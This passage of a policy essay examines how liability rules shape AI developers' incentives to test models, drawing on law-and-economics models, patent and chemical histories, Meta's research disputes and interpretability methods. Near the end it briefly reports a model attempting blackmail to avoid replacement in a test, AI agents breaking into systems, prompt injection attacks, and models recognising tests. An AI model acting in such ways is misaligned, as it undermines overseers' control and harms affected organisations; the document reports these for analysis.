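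But Birch now knows about the remaining danger, and a court might award punitive damages for it. If damages for known risks are *m* times the harm, testing under strict liability costs Birch 4 + *m* million dollars. Not testing still costs $10 million, because Birch would not know of the flaw and would owe only ordinary compensation. Testing is therefore cheaper only if *m* is below 6.

American courts could push *m* above that limit. A punitive award of five times the compensation makes *m* equal to 6, and the Supreme Court's rough cap is nine times. But Birch's decision depends on the average over all claims. If a quarter of them led to punitive awards of nine times the compensation and the rest to ordinary damages, *m* would average 3.25, and Birch would still test. Punitive damages for known risks can therefore undo the main advantage of strict liability, but only if they are both large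 and common.

### Whether courts judge the decision to test

In the example, everything under negligence depends on whether a court blames Birch for not testing. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, worked out how the incentive changes with the details of the negligence rule. His firms have no insurance and care only about their average costs. Strict liability leads them to gather the right amount of information, and to take the right precautions once they have it. Under negligence, the result depends on what the court compares the firm's conduct with:

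- If reasonable care includes becoming informed, a firm that fails to do so is liable whatever other precautions it took. This gives it the right incentive to test.
- The incentive is also right if the court asks what precautions a firm would have taken after making a sensible decision about whether to test.
- If the court expects the precautions of a fully informed firm, even where the information was not worth its cost, firms test too much.
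- If the court asks only whether the precautions were reasonable given what the firm actually knew, firms test too little.

A firm can test too much, as the incomplete repair shows. Suppose the test costs $7.5 million. The test, the repairs and the remaining harm then cost everyone a total of $10.5 million, slightly more than the $10 million of harm that testing is meant to prevent. A court that expects full knowledge would make Birch pay the whole $10 million if Birch did not test. If Birch tests and repairs, it has met the standard and owes nothing for the remaining harm, so it pays only $9.5 million. Birch therefore tests, even though testing raises the total cost by $0.5 million.

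A court has to decide different questions under each of these rules. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2015), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, extended Shavell's analysis to firms that dislike risk and can buy insurance. They note that a court has to establish whether the firm was informed if the rule requires firms to be informed or judges them by what they knew. A court that asks what a sensible firm would have done doesn't have to establish this, but it does have to judge whether the test was worth its cost. That seems manageable for the dosing flaw, because a few long conversations are cheap, but it would be much harder for a year of research into a model's internal workings.

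Shavell points out that negligence gives firms too little reason to improve any part of their conduct that courts cannot easily include in the standard of care, such as research and development. Under strict liability, Birch gains from any research that prevents more harm than it costs, but under negligence it gains mainly from research that a jury would have expected it to do.

### A standard fitted to each firm's risk

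So far we have assumed that the firm cares only about averages. A small company might also worry about a single very large bill, and this can give it a reason not to test even if testing is free.

In another version of the example, the test is free but the repair costs $35 million. If Birch tests, it has an 80 per cent chance of paying nothing and a 20 per cent chance of paying $35 million, or $7 million on average. If it does not test, it can buy liability insurance for a fair premium of $10 million, equal to the damages it would owe on average. Testing is cheaper on average, but with insurance Birch knows exactly what it will pay.

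Crocker and Doherty (2000), in *Why people buy liability insurance under the rule of simple negligence*, studied a choice of this kind. In their model, the care that the law requires depends on how dangerous each injurer is, which nobody knows at first. Finding out costs nothing, but anyone who does enters a "classification lottery", because they may learn that they have to take expensive precautions. People can avoid the lottery by staying ignorant and buying insurance that covers safe and dangerous people together. Crocker and Doherty expect some people to insure and others to become informed and take care. They do not consider this a market failure, because they find that voluntary insurance benefits some people without making anyone worse off.

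The result changes if every injurer must meet the same standard. Bajtelsmit and Thistle studied this case in earlier work on the "reasonable person" standard, the usual one in American negligence law. A firm that learns it is unusually dangerous does not have to do anything extra, so finding out cannot leave it worse off. A firm that learns it is unusually safe may be able to save money by taking less care than the standard requires and insuring against the resulting claims.

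Information is therefore valuable to firms only when meeting the standard costs a safe firm more than taking less care and buying insurance. If the standard requires $6 million of precautions, and a safe firm could instead spend $1 million on precautions and $3 million on insurance, it saves $2 million by learning that it is safe. If the insurance cost $6 million, the safe firm would do better to meet the standard, and no firm would gain by finding out whether it is safe.

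This is less reassuring for AI than it seems. The firm profits from learning that it can safely do less, but has no reason to act if it learns that it is more dangerous than others. The standard for AI developers is also only partly uniform. Courts would compare Birch with other competent developers, but they may also expect it to address any flaw it knows about. In this respect, Birch faces the lottery that Crocker and Doherty describe.

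### Insurance under strict liability

Even under strict liability, a firm may gain by not testing. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that when no insurance is available, even a firm that dislikes risk always gains by learning how dangerous its activity is, because it can then choose better precautions. But if the firm can buy insurance at a fair price, learning this may leave it worse off.

With the $35 million repair, Birch again has to choose between a fixed premium of $10 million and testing, a gamble that costs $7 million on average, because it owes the full harm under strict liability. Economists often describe a dislike of risk with a logarithmic formula, in which losing half of what you have is equally bad whether you are rich or poor. By that formula, if Birch is worth $50 million, the gamble is as bad as a guaranteed loss of about $10.7 million, so it pays the premium and doesn't test.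 If it is worth $1 billion, the gamble is only as bad as losing about $7.1 million, so it tests. A bill of this size might therefore deter a start-up from testing, but it would hardly deter a frontier developer worth many billions.

Bajtelsmit and Thistle find that, under strict liability, information is worth the same to the firm as to society. If Birch prefers ignorance, society is also better off when Birch stays ignorant, because victims receive full compensation either way and the firm avoids a risk it dislikes. Whether this is acceptable depends almost entirely on whether money can fully compensate the victims. It cannot do so for a death or a serious injury, so in those cases the firm's preference is a poor guide to what is best for everyone.

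A better insurance policy can also make the firm want to test. Under the policy that Bajtelsmit and Thistle design, everyone pays the same premium, and those who test and learn that they are dangerous get a rebate for the extra cost of taking the necessary precautions. In the example, Birch would pay a $7 million premium, and the insurer would pay for the $35 million repair if the test found a flaw. Birch would then test, because its cost would be $7 million whatever the result. It would have to buy the policy before seeing the results, since a firm that already knew its model was sound would not want to pay for other firms' repairs.

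The insurer would also need to know whether Birch had really tested and repaired the model. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, warns that insurers and policyholders sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers as a way to limit liability. An insurer with that preference is unlikely to offer to pay for repairs.

Negligence can still give a firm a stronger incentive to become informed than strict liability does. If the law requires a firm to become informed, and the firm does so and takes proper care, it owes nothing for the accidents that still happen. Bajtelsmit and Thistle find that this makes information more valuable to the firm than under strict liability, though insurance can still make ignorance more attractive. They also find that information never has a negative value if courts base the standard on whether becoming informed was worthwhile.

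### A duty to publish can discourage testing

A firm may avoid testing to protect its sales as well as to limit its liability. If a law forces Birch to publish whatever it finds, a bad result may drive away customers.

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) compares firms that must publish what they learn with firms that may keep it secret. When disclosure is voluntary, a firm publishes good results and hides bad ones. Customers are suspicious of a firm that publishes nothing, but they cannot tell whether it is hiding a bad result or never tested. This makes testing less risky for the firm, so more firms test than when disclosure is mandatory.

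For example, leaving liability aside, suppose a clean result would bring Birch $3 million in extra profit and admitting a flaw would cost it $8 million, both compared with publishing nothing. If Birch can hide a bad result, the 80 per cent chance of a clean one makes the test worth $2.4 million, which is more than its $2 million cost, so Birch tests. If it has to publish either way, the 20 per cent chance of having to admit a flaw reduces the test's value to $0.8 million, so it does not test.

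Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better for society. Compulsory publication makes better use of what firms know, but firms may know less under it. The same is true under negligence. Under strict liability, the choice of rule makes no difference in their main model, because customers who expect full compensation don't need to worry about the risk. That reasoning is too simple for the dosing flaw, because a kidney patient would much rather avoid the wrong dose than be compensated for it, and a published warning might help the patient avoid it.

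A duty to publish test results largely stops discouraging testing if the law also specifies which tests firms must run. For instance, American rules require bicycle makers to test their brakes with a 150-pound rider, so a maker cannot avoid learning whether the brakes pass. But Polinsky and Shavell note that makers do not have to test with a heavier rider. An AI regulator would face the same difficulty on a much larger scale, because it would have to list the conversations that developers must test.

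### Where these assumptions fail for AI

Birch's test always finds the flaw, but no test of a frontier model is certain to do so. With a less reliable test, Birch could pay for testing and still cause the harm. Under strict liability and with the original numbers, testing saves Birch money on average only if it has more than a one in four chance of catching an existing flaw. According to *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a paper on evaluating frontier AI, developers tend to design their own evaluations to confirm that a model is ready for release, not to find as many failures as possible. Testing before release also misses attack methods that people develop afterwards. The paper cites a report by the security company CrowdStrike that attackers injected malicious prompts into AI tools at more than 90 organisations during 2025.

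Weak tests are a particular problem for safe harbours. Suppose the law protects Birch if it tests and repairs everything it finds. A good test costs Birch $2 million, plus an average of $2 million for repairs. A useless test also costs $2 million but never finds anything to repair, so Birch spends less, and the total cost to everyone is again $12 million. Requiring repair therefore isn't enough unless somebody also checks the quality of the test.

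Strict liability removes the reward for ignorance but does not correct overconfidence. In the example, Birch also knows the odds, but a developer that has not tested its model can only guess them. Under strict liability, the test is worth its cost if the chance of a flaw is above 5 per cent. If Birch's managers sincerely believe the chance is 2 per cent, they will not test, even though the true chance is 20 per cent and Birch will have to pay for all the harm.

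Strict liability works in the example because victims can always identify the model that hurt them and Birch can always pay. If victims can trace only 30 per cent of the harm to Birch, not testing costs the firm $3 million, so it doesn't test. *The Watchtower Imperative* says that harms which develop slowly are especially hard to attribute. Birch would also have less incentive to test if the harm could bankrupt it, as in Ramakrishnan's example.

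The basic example also has only one decision, made before release, but a developer can go on learning about its model for years after people start using it. Ben-Shahar's *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products* shows that heavier liability after a recall can lead manufacturers to leave products on the market for too long, and that the law weakens their incentive to learn about the risks of products already in use. A developer that discovers a flaw in a popular model may similarly have to choose between withdrawing it, which could invite lawsuits over past injuries, and leaving it in use. It can avoid that choice by not studying complaints closely.

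People who use a model can often prevent harm too. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, model an expert, such as a doctor, who relies on an AI system and can check its answers with some effort. If the expert is liable for harm to a client, the expert has the right incentive to check, but the developer has too little reason to make the system accurate. Making the developer liable gives it more reason to improve accuracy but gives the expert less reason to check. They find that holding the expert liable is better only when checking is critical, and may stop being better as the technology becomes more accurate. In Birch's case, if pharmacists caught 70 per cent of the dangerous answers, the expected harm without a test would fall from $10 million to $3 million. A $4 million programme of testing and repair would then no longer be worthwhile, leaving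 aside the cost of the pharmacists' time.

One developer's test can also benefit others. Polinsky and Shavell rule this out by assuming that every firm sells a different product, but language models have much in common, so Alder's report could help Birch. Suppose the test costs $9 million and two developers have models that either both have a certain flaw or both lack it. Neither would test alone, because testing and repairing would cost $11 million on average and avoid only $10 million of harm. Together they would pay an average of $13 million, including repairs to both models, and avoid $20 million of harm. Strict liability gives neither developer a reason to count the other's saving, though they could agree to share the cost.

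A developer may also have reasons to test that are unrelated to liability. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that developers may improve their reputations by accepting credible independent scrutiny and showing how they respond to the weaknesses it finds. Even if the law punished developers only for dangers they knew about, Birch would test if testing brought it more than $4 million in business. The paper also suggests ways to limit the legal and reputational risk, including confidentiality agreements and clauses that let a developer withdraw before the findings are published. Such clauses could encourage more testing, for the reason Polinsky and Shavell give, but they would also let a developer publish only the results it liked.

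## Whether firms avoid finding out

In theory, a company avoids looking for dangers when knowing about them would cost it more than not knowing. This is hard to confirm in real companies, because they rarely admit that they prefer not to know something. American patent law is an exception, since lawyers have openly advised engineers not to read patents.

### Engineers told not to read patents

A company that infringes a US patent owes the owner at least a reasonable licence fee in compensation, even if it did not know the patent existed. A judge can as much as triple that sum, but generally only if the infringement was wilful. The owner can hardly prove wilfulness unless the company knew about the patent before the lawsuit, which the owner can show if one of the company's engineers had read it.

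Many companies' lawyers therefore told engineers not to read patents. Tripling the median award of about $10 million would cost a company another $20 million. *An Empirical Study* (Sandrik, 2021) collects evidence of this advice. In 2004 the National Research Council, which advises the US government, described a practice of deliberately avoiding knowledge of patents. In 2009 the head of a computer industry association wrote that in-house lawyers had "routinely discouraged, if not forbidden" engineers from reading them. The advice defeats one purpose of patents, which is to publish inventions so that others can learn from them.

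Engineers do not always follow such advice. In 1994 the economist Wesley Cohen and colleagues surveyed managers of research units at American manufacturers, and 49 per cent said patents had been a moderately or very important source of information for a recent project. In Japan the figure was 85 per cent. The gap fits the theory, because Japanese courts cannot triple damages, but research habits in the two countries may differ for other reasons. In a 2003 survey of companies that own patents, answered mostly by senior legal staff, 35 per cent said their company always read patents before starting new research or development.

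In a 2010 survey, 211 nanotechnology researchers were asked why they read or avoided patents. Of the 76 who had never read one for research, 86 per cent thought patents contained nothing useful to them, and only two selected legal worries as a reason. But three quarters of the respondents worked at universities, where few people sell products that might infringe a patent, and only a fifth of the scientists who received the survey replied.

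Electronics and software companies are a better test. Stanford Law School reports that in a later survey by Lisa Larrimore Ouellette, a law professor there, 37 per cent of researchers in those fields said they had been told not to read patents. Across all the fields surveyed, however, legal worries deterred few researchers from reading them.

The courts have changed the rule several times. In *Underwater Devices v. Morrison-Knudsen* (1983), the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, upheld triple damages against a contractor that had turned down a $200,000 licence and relied on an eight-sentence opinion from its own lawyer, who was not a patent specialist. After that, a company that knew of a relevant patent had to take care to find out whether it was infringing. In practice that often meant buying a legal opinion for $20,000 to $100,000 per patent, so reading a patent could be expensive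 even for a company that had done nothing wrong.

In 2007 the Federal Circuit replaced this duty of care with a recklessness test, under which a company could avoid higher damages by raising a reasonable defence, even one its lawyers thought of after the lawsuit began. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Halo Electronics v. Pulse Electronics* (2016). It gave trial judges more discretion, but told them to reserve higher damages for egregious misconduct.

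Sandrik examined 260 final decisions on wilfulness between 2010 and 2020. Courts found wilful infringement in 110, increased the damages in 70 and tripled them in 16. In trials without a jury, judges found wilfulness in 8 per cent of cases before *Halo* and 27 per cent after. But in all six cases in which they found that a wilful infringer had acted in good faith, they declined to increase the damages. Sandrik concludes that reading patents does not by itself lead to higher damages, and that companies should stop discouraging it.

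The lawyers' advice may still have been rational. The study leaves out settlements, in which the threat of tripled damages may have raised the price, and Sandrik accepts that a company's ignorance still leaves the patent owner with less proof. But a policy of not reading patents can itself lead to a claim of wilful blindness. In *Motiva Patents, LLC v. Sony Corporation et al* (2019), a patent owner alleged that the electronics company HTC had such a policy, and a judge in the Eastern District of Texas held that the allegation was enough to let the claim go ahead. Other district courts reached mixed results on similar policies that year, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Willful Blindness and Enhanced Damages*.

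There is strong evidence from patent law that a legal penalty for knowledge led lawyers to recommend ignorance. The evidence on how much engineers changed their behaviour is weaker. Lawyers kept giving this advice after 2007, when wilfulness had become harder to prove, so a new safe harbour for AI testing might not change their habits quickly. But AI developers give up more by staying ignorant, because Birch can hardly sell a medical model to hospitals without running some tests, whereas an engineer can design a good phone without reading anyone's patents.

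### Chemicals that nobody tested

Wagner argues in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) that injury law discourages companies from studying the long-term effects of their products. Suppose a factory worker develops cancer 20 years after handling a solvent. To win compensation, the worker must produce scientific evidence that the solvent can cause that cancer. The worker will probably lose if nobody has studied the solvent, but if the manufacturer has studied it and found a danger, the worker's lawyers can use the results.

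Courts have recognised a duty to test, as in the asbestos cases, but it does not solve this problem. A worker who proves that the manufacturer carelessly failed to test the solvent must still show that the solvent caused the cancer, and the missing tests might have been the only way to show it. Wagner adds that even an excellent testing programme does not reliably protect a manufacturer from lawsuits.

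Some ignorance is unavoidable. Researchers would have to feed a chemical to three million animals, and compare them with three million others, to show with 95 per cent confidence that it causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million. Wagner's complaint is about uncertainty that ordinary research could reduce, not about manufacturers' failure to run experiments like this. The National Research Council had identified 33 laboratory tests for assessing a chemical's dangers, and one or two of them could provide a first screening.

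The Council had also estimated, in 1984, how much testing companies and others had already done. Wagner's argument relies heavily on these figures:

| Type of substance | Number of substances | Share with no toxicity information |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs and their ingredients | 1,815 | 25% |
| Pesticides and their ingredients | 3,350 | 38% |
| Food additives | 8,627 | 46% |
| Cosmetic ingredients | 3,410 | 56% |
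| Other chemicals, at least 1 million pounds a year | 12,860 | 78% |
| Other chemicals, less than 1 million pounds a year | 13,911 | 76% |
| Other chemicals, production unknown | 21,752 | 82% |

About 80 per cent of the 48,523 chemicals in the last three rows had no toxicity information. The Council judged 57 of the 170 tests it reviewed on these chemicals to be inadequate.

These figures show that manufacturers left many chemicals untested, but not that injury law was the reason. Wagner gave several other reasons. Testing a chemical for cancer cost $2 million to $4 million in the mid-1990s. Customers usually assumed that products were safe, so a manufacturer gained few sales by testing, and competitors could use the results without paying for them. A manager who skipped a test might have moved to another job by the time anyone fell ill. Wagner also noted that nobody appeared to have measured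 how liability affected testing for harm that takes years to appear.

The differences between rows suggest that regulation mattered. Drugs and pesticides had the best testing records, and regulators generally require tests before these products go on sale, though people injured by them can also sue the manufacturer. High-volume chemicals, which were likely to reach more people, had no better record than the others, so fear of lawsuits was evidently not leading manufacturers to focus their testing on the chemicals that could injure the most people.

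The Environmental Defense Fund's *Toxic Ignorance* (1997) reported that basic safety facts were still missing for most of the important chemicals in American commerce, more than a decade after the Council's survey. In 1998 the EPA asked manufacturers to supply basic data on the chemicals they produced in the largest quantities, and they volunteered to do so for more than 2,000 of them. Injury law had not changed, but publicity had grown, and manufacturers had reason to expect compulsory testing if they refused.

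The history of PFOA, a chemical DuPont used to make non-stick coatings, shows how much new knowledge can cost a company. In 2005 DuPont settled a lawsuit by people who lived near its plant in West Virginia and agreed to pay for a health study, in which about 69,000 people took part. The scientists found probable links between PFOA and six diseases, and the settlement then barred DuPont from denying that the chemical could cause them. In 2017 DuPont and a company it had spun off agreed to pay about $670 million to settle about 3,500 claims. Without the study, many of the claimants would have struggled to prove their cases. A company that foresaw this result would have had good reason not to commission the study voluntarily.

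In later work on environmental law, Wagner (2004) argues that when the stakes are high, companies also invest in discrediting public research that suggests their activities are harmful. In *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, Wagner (2022) argues that liability rules should make companies investigate what they have deliberately avoided learning. This proposal builds on law professor Alexandra Lahav's "knowledge remedy", under which a court could order a company that failed to investigate its product to pay for the missing research.

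The comparison with chemicals fits some AI harms better than others. Wagner accepts that the argument may not apply to injuries that appear straight after exposure, because their cause is usually easier to prove. A patient who follows Birch's dosing advice and falls ill that evening can show the conversation to a doctor. A teenager who becomes depressed after two years of daily conversations with a chatbot is more like the factory worker, because many other things could have caused the depression. Without research on large numbers of users, the family and the company may not know whether the chatbot caused it.

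### Meta's research on its users

Meta, then called Facebook, did carry out research of this kind on Instagram, which it owns. In September 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* published findings from documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former employee. According to one internal slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. The company replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues. It added that for 11 of the 12 problems in the study, more of the girls who struggled with the problem said Instagram helped than said it made things worse. Dozens of American states sued Meta in 2023 and cited its internal research.

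That month Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wondered in an email whether the company should change its approach to research on social issues. He observed that Apple did not seem to study such issues and attracted less criticism. The email became public through New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta. It is rare direct evidence of a chief executive considering whether research was worth the trouble it caused, though the trouble he described was public criticism rather than legal liability.

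In September 2025, current and former employees told Congress that Meta's lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes blocked research on children's safety in virtual reality. According to *The Washington Post*, after the 2021 leak Meta had suggested two ways for researchers to reduce the risks of sensitive work. They could involve lawyers, so that attorney-client privilege would protect their communications, or describe their findings more vaguely and avoid words such as "illegal". Jason Sattizahn, a former researcher, also said that a manager had made him delete evidence that a child under ten had received sexual propositions.

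Meta said the employees had used a few examples to construct a false narrative. It had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022, including some on young people's safety. It also said that privacy rules required it to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. Those rules are a plausible reason for deleting a recording, but they do not explain the advice about vague wording.

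The following month, a judge in Washington, D.C., ruled that Meta could not use attorney-client privilege to withhold certain documents, because there was reason to think its lawyers had advised researchers to block or remove findings to limit liability. Meta said these were routine legal discussions and that nobody had destroyed any research. The ruling concerned access to evidence, so it did not settle whether Meta had done anything unlawful. It is the most direct evidence in the dispute that liability itself influenced what researchers recorded.

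A court filing by American school districts, made public in November 2025, described Project Mercury, a study that Meta began in 2020. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. According to the filing, Meta then ended the project and told staff that negative media coverage had influenced the results. Meta said it had stopped the study because the method was flawed. This criticism has some merit, because participants knew they had given up Facebook, and people who expect to feel better often report that they do. But Meta could have tried a better method if it wanted a reliable answer.

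Two juries heard about Meta's internal research in early 2026. In Los Angeles, a young woman said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. Her lawyers used a survey of about 1,000 teenagers and their parents that Meta had carried out with the University of Chicago. In the survey, parental supervision had little connection with how attentive teenagers were to their own social media use. The jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent. It awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70 per cent. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in penalties for misleading the public about safety. Meta disagreed with both verdicts.

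Nobody can say how much the research affected either jury, which also heard witnesses and saw many other documents. But the plaintiffs could use research that Meta had completed, and the school districts were using Meta's decision to stop Project Mercury. A company that had never hired the researchers would have produced neither kind of evidence. The legal incentive to avoid research may therefore be strongest before a company has begun to study its users, when there is nothing yet to leak. That is also when outsiders are least likely to notice a decision not to look.

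### Candour as evidence against AI developers

AI developers have already said a great deal about the dangers of their products. In October 2026, columnists at Axios predicted that these statements would hurt the companies in court. A plaintiff's lawyer could read a chief executive's public warnings to a jury and point out that the company had sold the product anyway. The lawyer could also obtain internal documents through discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant evidence before trial. The columnists concluded that the companies that warn most honestly create the most evidence that harm was foreseeable, and that their lawyers will probably push for less candour, though they gave no example of a lawyer who had done so.

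The legal risk of candour depends on what a company discloses. A general warning that AI could be dangerous adds little to what a jury could learn from the rest of the industry. A report on a particular defect, such as Alder's, is much more useful to a plaintiff. A lawyer who wanted to limit liability would therefore worry more about test results and emails than about an executive's speeches.

Disclosure can also help a developer. Axios expects the companies' lawyers to argue that the companies often spoke about dangers and worked to protect users. If a patient claims that Alder failed to warn of the dosing flaw, a clear warning on the screen may be Alder's best defence, and it would help more than a technical report that no patient would read.

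In 2020, before ChatGPT was released, researchers at Google and elsewhere showed that a language model could repeat personal details from its training data, such as names and phone numbers. One of them, Nicholas Carlini, complained in an internal email that Google's lawyers had insisted on changes to the paper, according to Reuters. The changes included replacing "concerns" with "considerations" and "dangers" with "risks". The researchers still published their main finding, so this is evidence that lawyers softened a disclosure, but not that they prevented a test.

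It is still unknown whether lawyers have persuaded a frontier developer to cancel a test. Such advice is normally confidential, and Meta's became public only through leaks and litigation. Competition can also lead a developer to test less, without any legal advice. Adam Raine's family alleges that this happened at OpenAI, which the company denies.

AI companies have published a large amount of safety research. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, counted 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. The papers came before the American state laws that now require frontier developers to publish information about risk, so those laws cannot explain them.

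But most of this research would be of little use to a plaintiff. Thirty-one of the papers were about better ways to train models with human feedback, and 19 were about interpretability. Only nine were about evaluating models for dangerous capabilities, and one created demonstrations of deception or similar behaviour. A paper on a new training method may help everyone build safer models without revealing a defect in any product. The number of papers therefore shows that companies invest in safety, but it is much weaker evidence that they look for and publish their own products' faults.

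Some disclosures do concern such faults. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4 had often tried to blackmail a fictional engineer in a test where it was about to be replaced. Anthropic and OpenAI also disclosed the break-ins by their agents in 2026, though OpenAI would have struggled to hide the Hugging Face breach because the victim could discover it. The blackmail result is better evidence of voluntary candour, because it came from Anthropic's own test and the company could have kept it secret.

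These examples contradict the simple prediction that fear of liability will make developers stop investigating their models, but they don't show that this fear has no effect. The Los Angeles verdict against Meta came only in March 2026, and many of the lawsuits against AI developers are still at an early stage. Developers' lawyers may become more cautious once they see how juries respond to a developer's own test results.

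### Telling other motives apart from the law

Companies have several reasons to study their models, whatever the law requires. Delaney and colleagues point out that a reputation for safety can attract customers and talented staff, and that some safety research also makes products more useful. For example, training with human feedback began partly as a safety technique and also made chatbots better at answering questions. Some founders and employees care about the risks regardless of any benefit to the business. A company that tests for any of these reasons may continue even if its lawyers would prefer it to stop.

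These motives make the law's effect hard to measure. Suppose ten developers face Birch's earlier choice under a rule that imposes liability only for known dangers, so each tests only if testing brings in more than $4 million of business. Testing would bring in $1 million for the first, $2 million for the second, and so on up to $10 million for the tenth, so six would test. An observer who saw those six testing might conclude that the rule was harmless, although all ten would have tested under strict liability.

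A better method is to compare what companies do before and after a change in the law that leaves most other things the same. For example, researchers could have asked engineers whether they read patents before and after the 2007 decision. If a state began to protect test results from use in lawsuits, researchers could see whether developers tested more. But frontier developers sell the same models across the country, so protection in one state might change little, and any change in testing might also come from a new generation of models.

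Comparing the dangers a developer studies with those it avoids studying may reveal more about its motives. Customers dislike wrong doses, so Alder has a commercial reason to look for them. A chatbot may be more profitable if it makes lonely people dependent on it, so its developer has little commercial reason to study dependence. A developer concerned about its reputation would test for dangers that journalists and recruits care about, such as help with weapons, even if no victim is likely to sue soon. If it studied those dangers closely but avoided studying ones that could produce thousands of ordinary lawsuits, fear of liability would be a more likely explanation than indifference to safety.

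Fear of lawsuits can also affect how a developer records its results. A developer that fears bad publicity may keep testing but publish less, and its researchers can still write frankly to one another. If it fears lawsuits, it also has reason to change its internal reports by sending them through lawyers, removing words such as "illegal" or asking staff to present their findings aloud. Meta's suggestions to its researchers followed this pattern. An AI developer that did the same might run as many tests as before but make it harder for its engineers to learn from the results.

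## Whether understanding can be measured well enough for a legal test

How well a developer understood its model may determine whether it qualifies for a safe harbour, meets a release condition or took reasonable care. The developer would have to prove its understanding with evidence that an outsider could check.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows what evidence a developer can offer. The company makes eight claims about the risk that its models will act against its intentions. One is that a severe, unknown problem running through a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". To support this claim, Anthropic cites its experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarial training, an analysis of the training it used, and its assessment of the finished models. It also lists limitations, including that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

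A regulator could easily confirm that Anthropic did this work, but would find it much harder to judge whether "very unlikely" is right, because that depends on how much anyone can infer from a model's internal workings and its behaviour in tests.

### Features and circuits

As a model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into three steps: breaking the network into components, describing what each component does, and checking whether the description is right.

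The network's individual units, or neurons, make poor components for analysis because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many of them. Researchers therefore train a second program to find patterns of activity, called *features*, that recur across many texts. One feature might become active whenever a text mentions kidney disease. Nobody labels the features in advance, so a researcher or another model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and proposes a meaning.

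A *circuit* is a set of features that affect one another and together produce a behaviour. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic asked a small model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped produce the answer "Austin". But the researchers wrote that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

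A circuit also explains only one response, or a family of similar ones, not the whole model. Researchers would like to read a network's weights like a computer program, which would cover every situation at once. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain one obstacle in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. A network has to pass information about many features through a limited channel, so some features end up with strong connections that do nothing useful. An expert witness might point to a strong connection between "kidney disease" and "lower the dose" as proof that Alder's model adjusts its advice, even though the model never uses that connection. Turner and colleagues studied the problem in a single-layer model, which is far simpler than any commercial one.

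### Translating internal activity into words

Newer methods translate activations into ordinary language instead of tracing the connections inside the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of the model being studied. One copy is trained to describe a set of activations in words, and the other to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original, so a description that leaves out something important should score badly.

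Alder could use this method on the dosing flaw by taking the activations from late in a long conversation, just before the model recommends a dose, and checking whether the description still mentions the kidney disease. If the descriptions usually mentioned it before safe answers and rarely before dangerous ones, Alder would have a good lead on the cause.

Such descriptions of a model would not yet be proof, because the training that produces them doesn't directly reward them for being true. A fluent description can contain details that correspond to nothing in the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions became more informative during training, and they confirmed their case studies with other methods. A related tool lists the concepts active in a model's middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by discarding noisy data but still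 had to filter spurious words out of the results.

Anthropic used these translations in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. They helped to diagnose unwanted behaviour and revealed cases in which the model had treated a situation as a test, though its answers did not show this.

### Checking an explanation by changing the model

The best way to check an explanation is to change the part of the model that supposedly causes a behaviour and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted. In the Dallas example, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones and the model answered "Sacramento".

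Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, give a more exact example. They wrote 129 two-choice questions, all of which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. When they added a sentence to each question suggesting that the user meant to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent, about chance. They traced the errors to an interaction between features for detecting harm and a feature for refusing requests, which kept the model from attending to the correct answer. Suppressing the refusal feature raised accuracy to 93 per cent.

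An experiment like this could be useful to a court because the other side's expert could repeat it. The expert could also suppress other features at random to see whether the effect was specific to the refusal feature. But the result covers one small model and one kind of question, and nine answers stayed wrong. Goel and colleagues ask readers to treat it like preliminary work a colleague describes at a lab meeting.

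In American federal courts, a judge decides whether jurors may hear evidence from an expert's method. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the judge considers, among other things, whether others can test the method, how often it is wrong, and whether specialists generally accept it. An explanation that has passed a test by intervention does fairly well on testability, but an unchecked translated description does badly because no one knows how often such descriptions are wrong for a new model in a new setting.

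### What the laboratories expect from these tools

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (3 December 2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had changed its priorities. The team had long aimed to understand networks completely by breaking them into components and describing how these interact, but this has proved difficult. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding the causes of bad behaviour and monitoring models for what their output leaves out. It also does some basic science.

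Anthropic already runs monitors built on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, as its members explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the company also examines internal activity, but only as a first step, and other models and then people review what is flagged.

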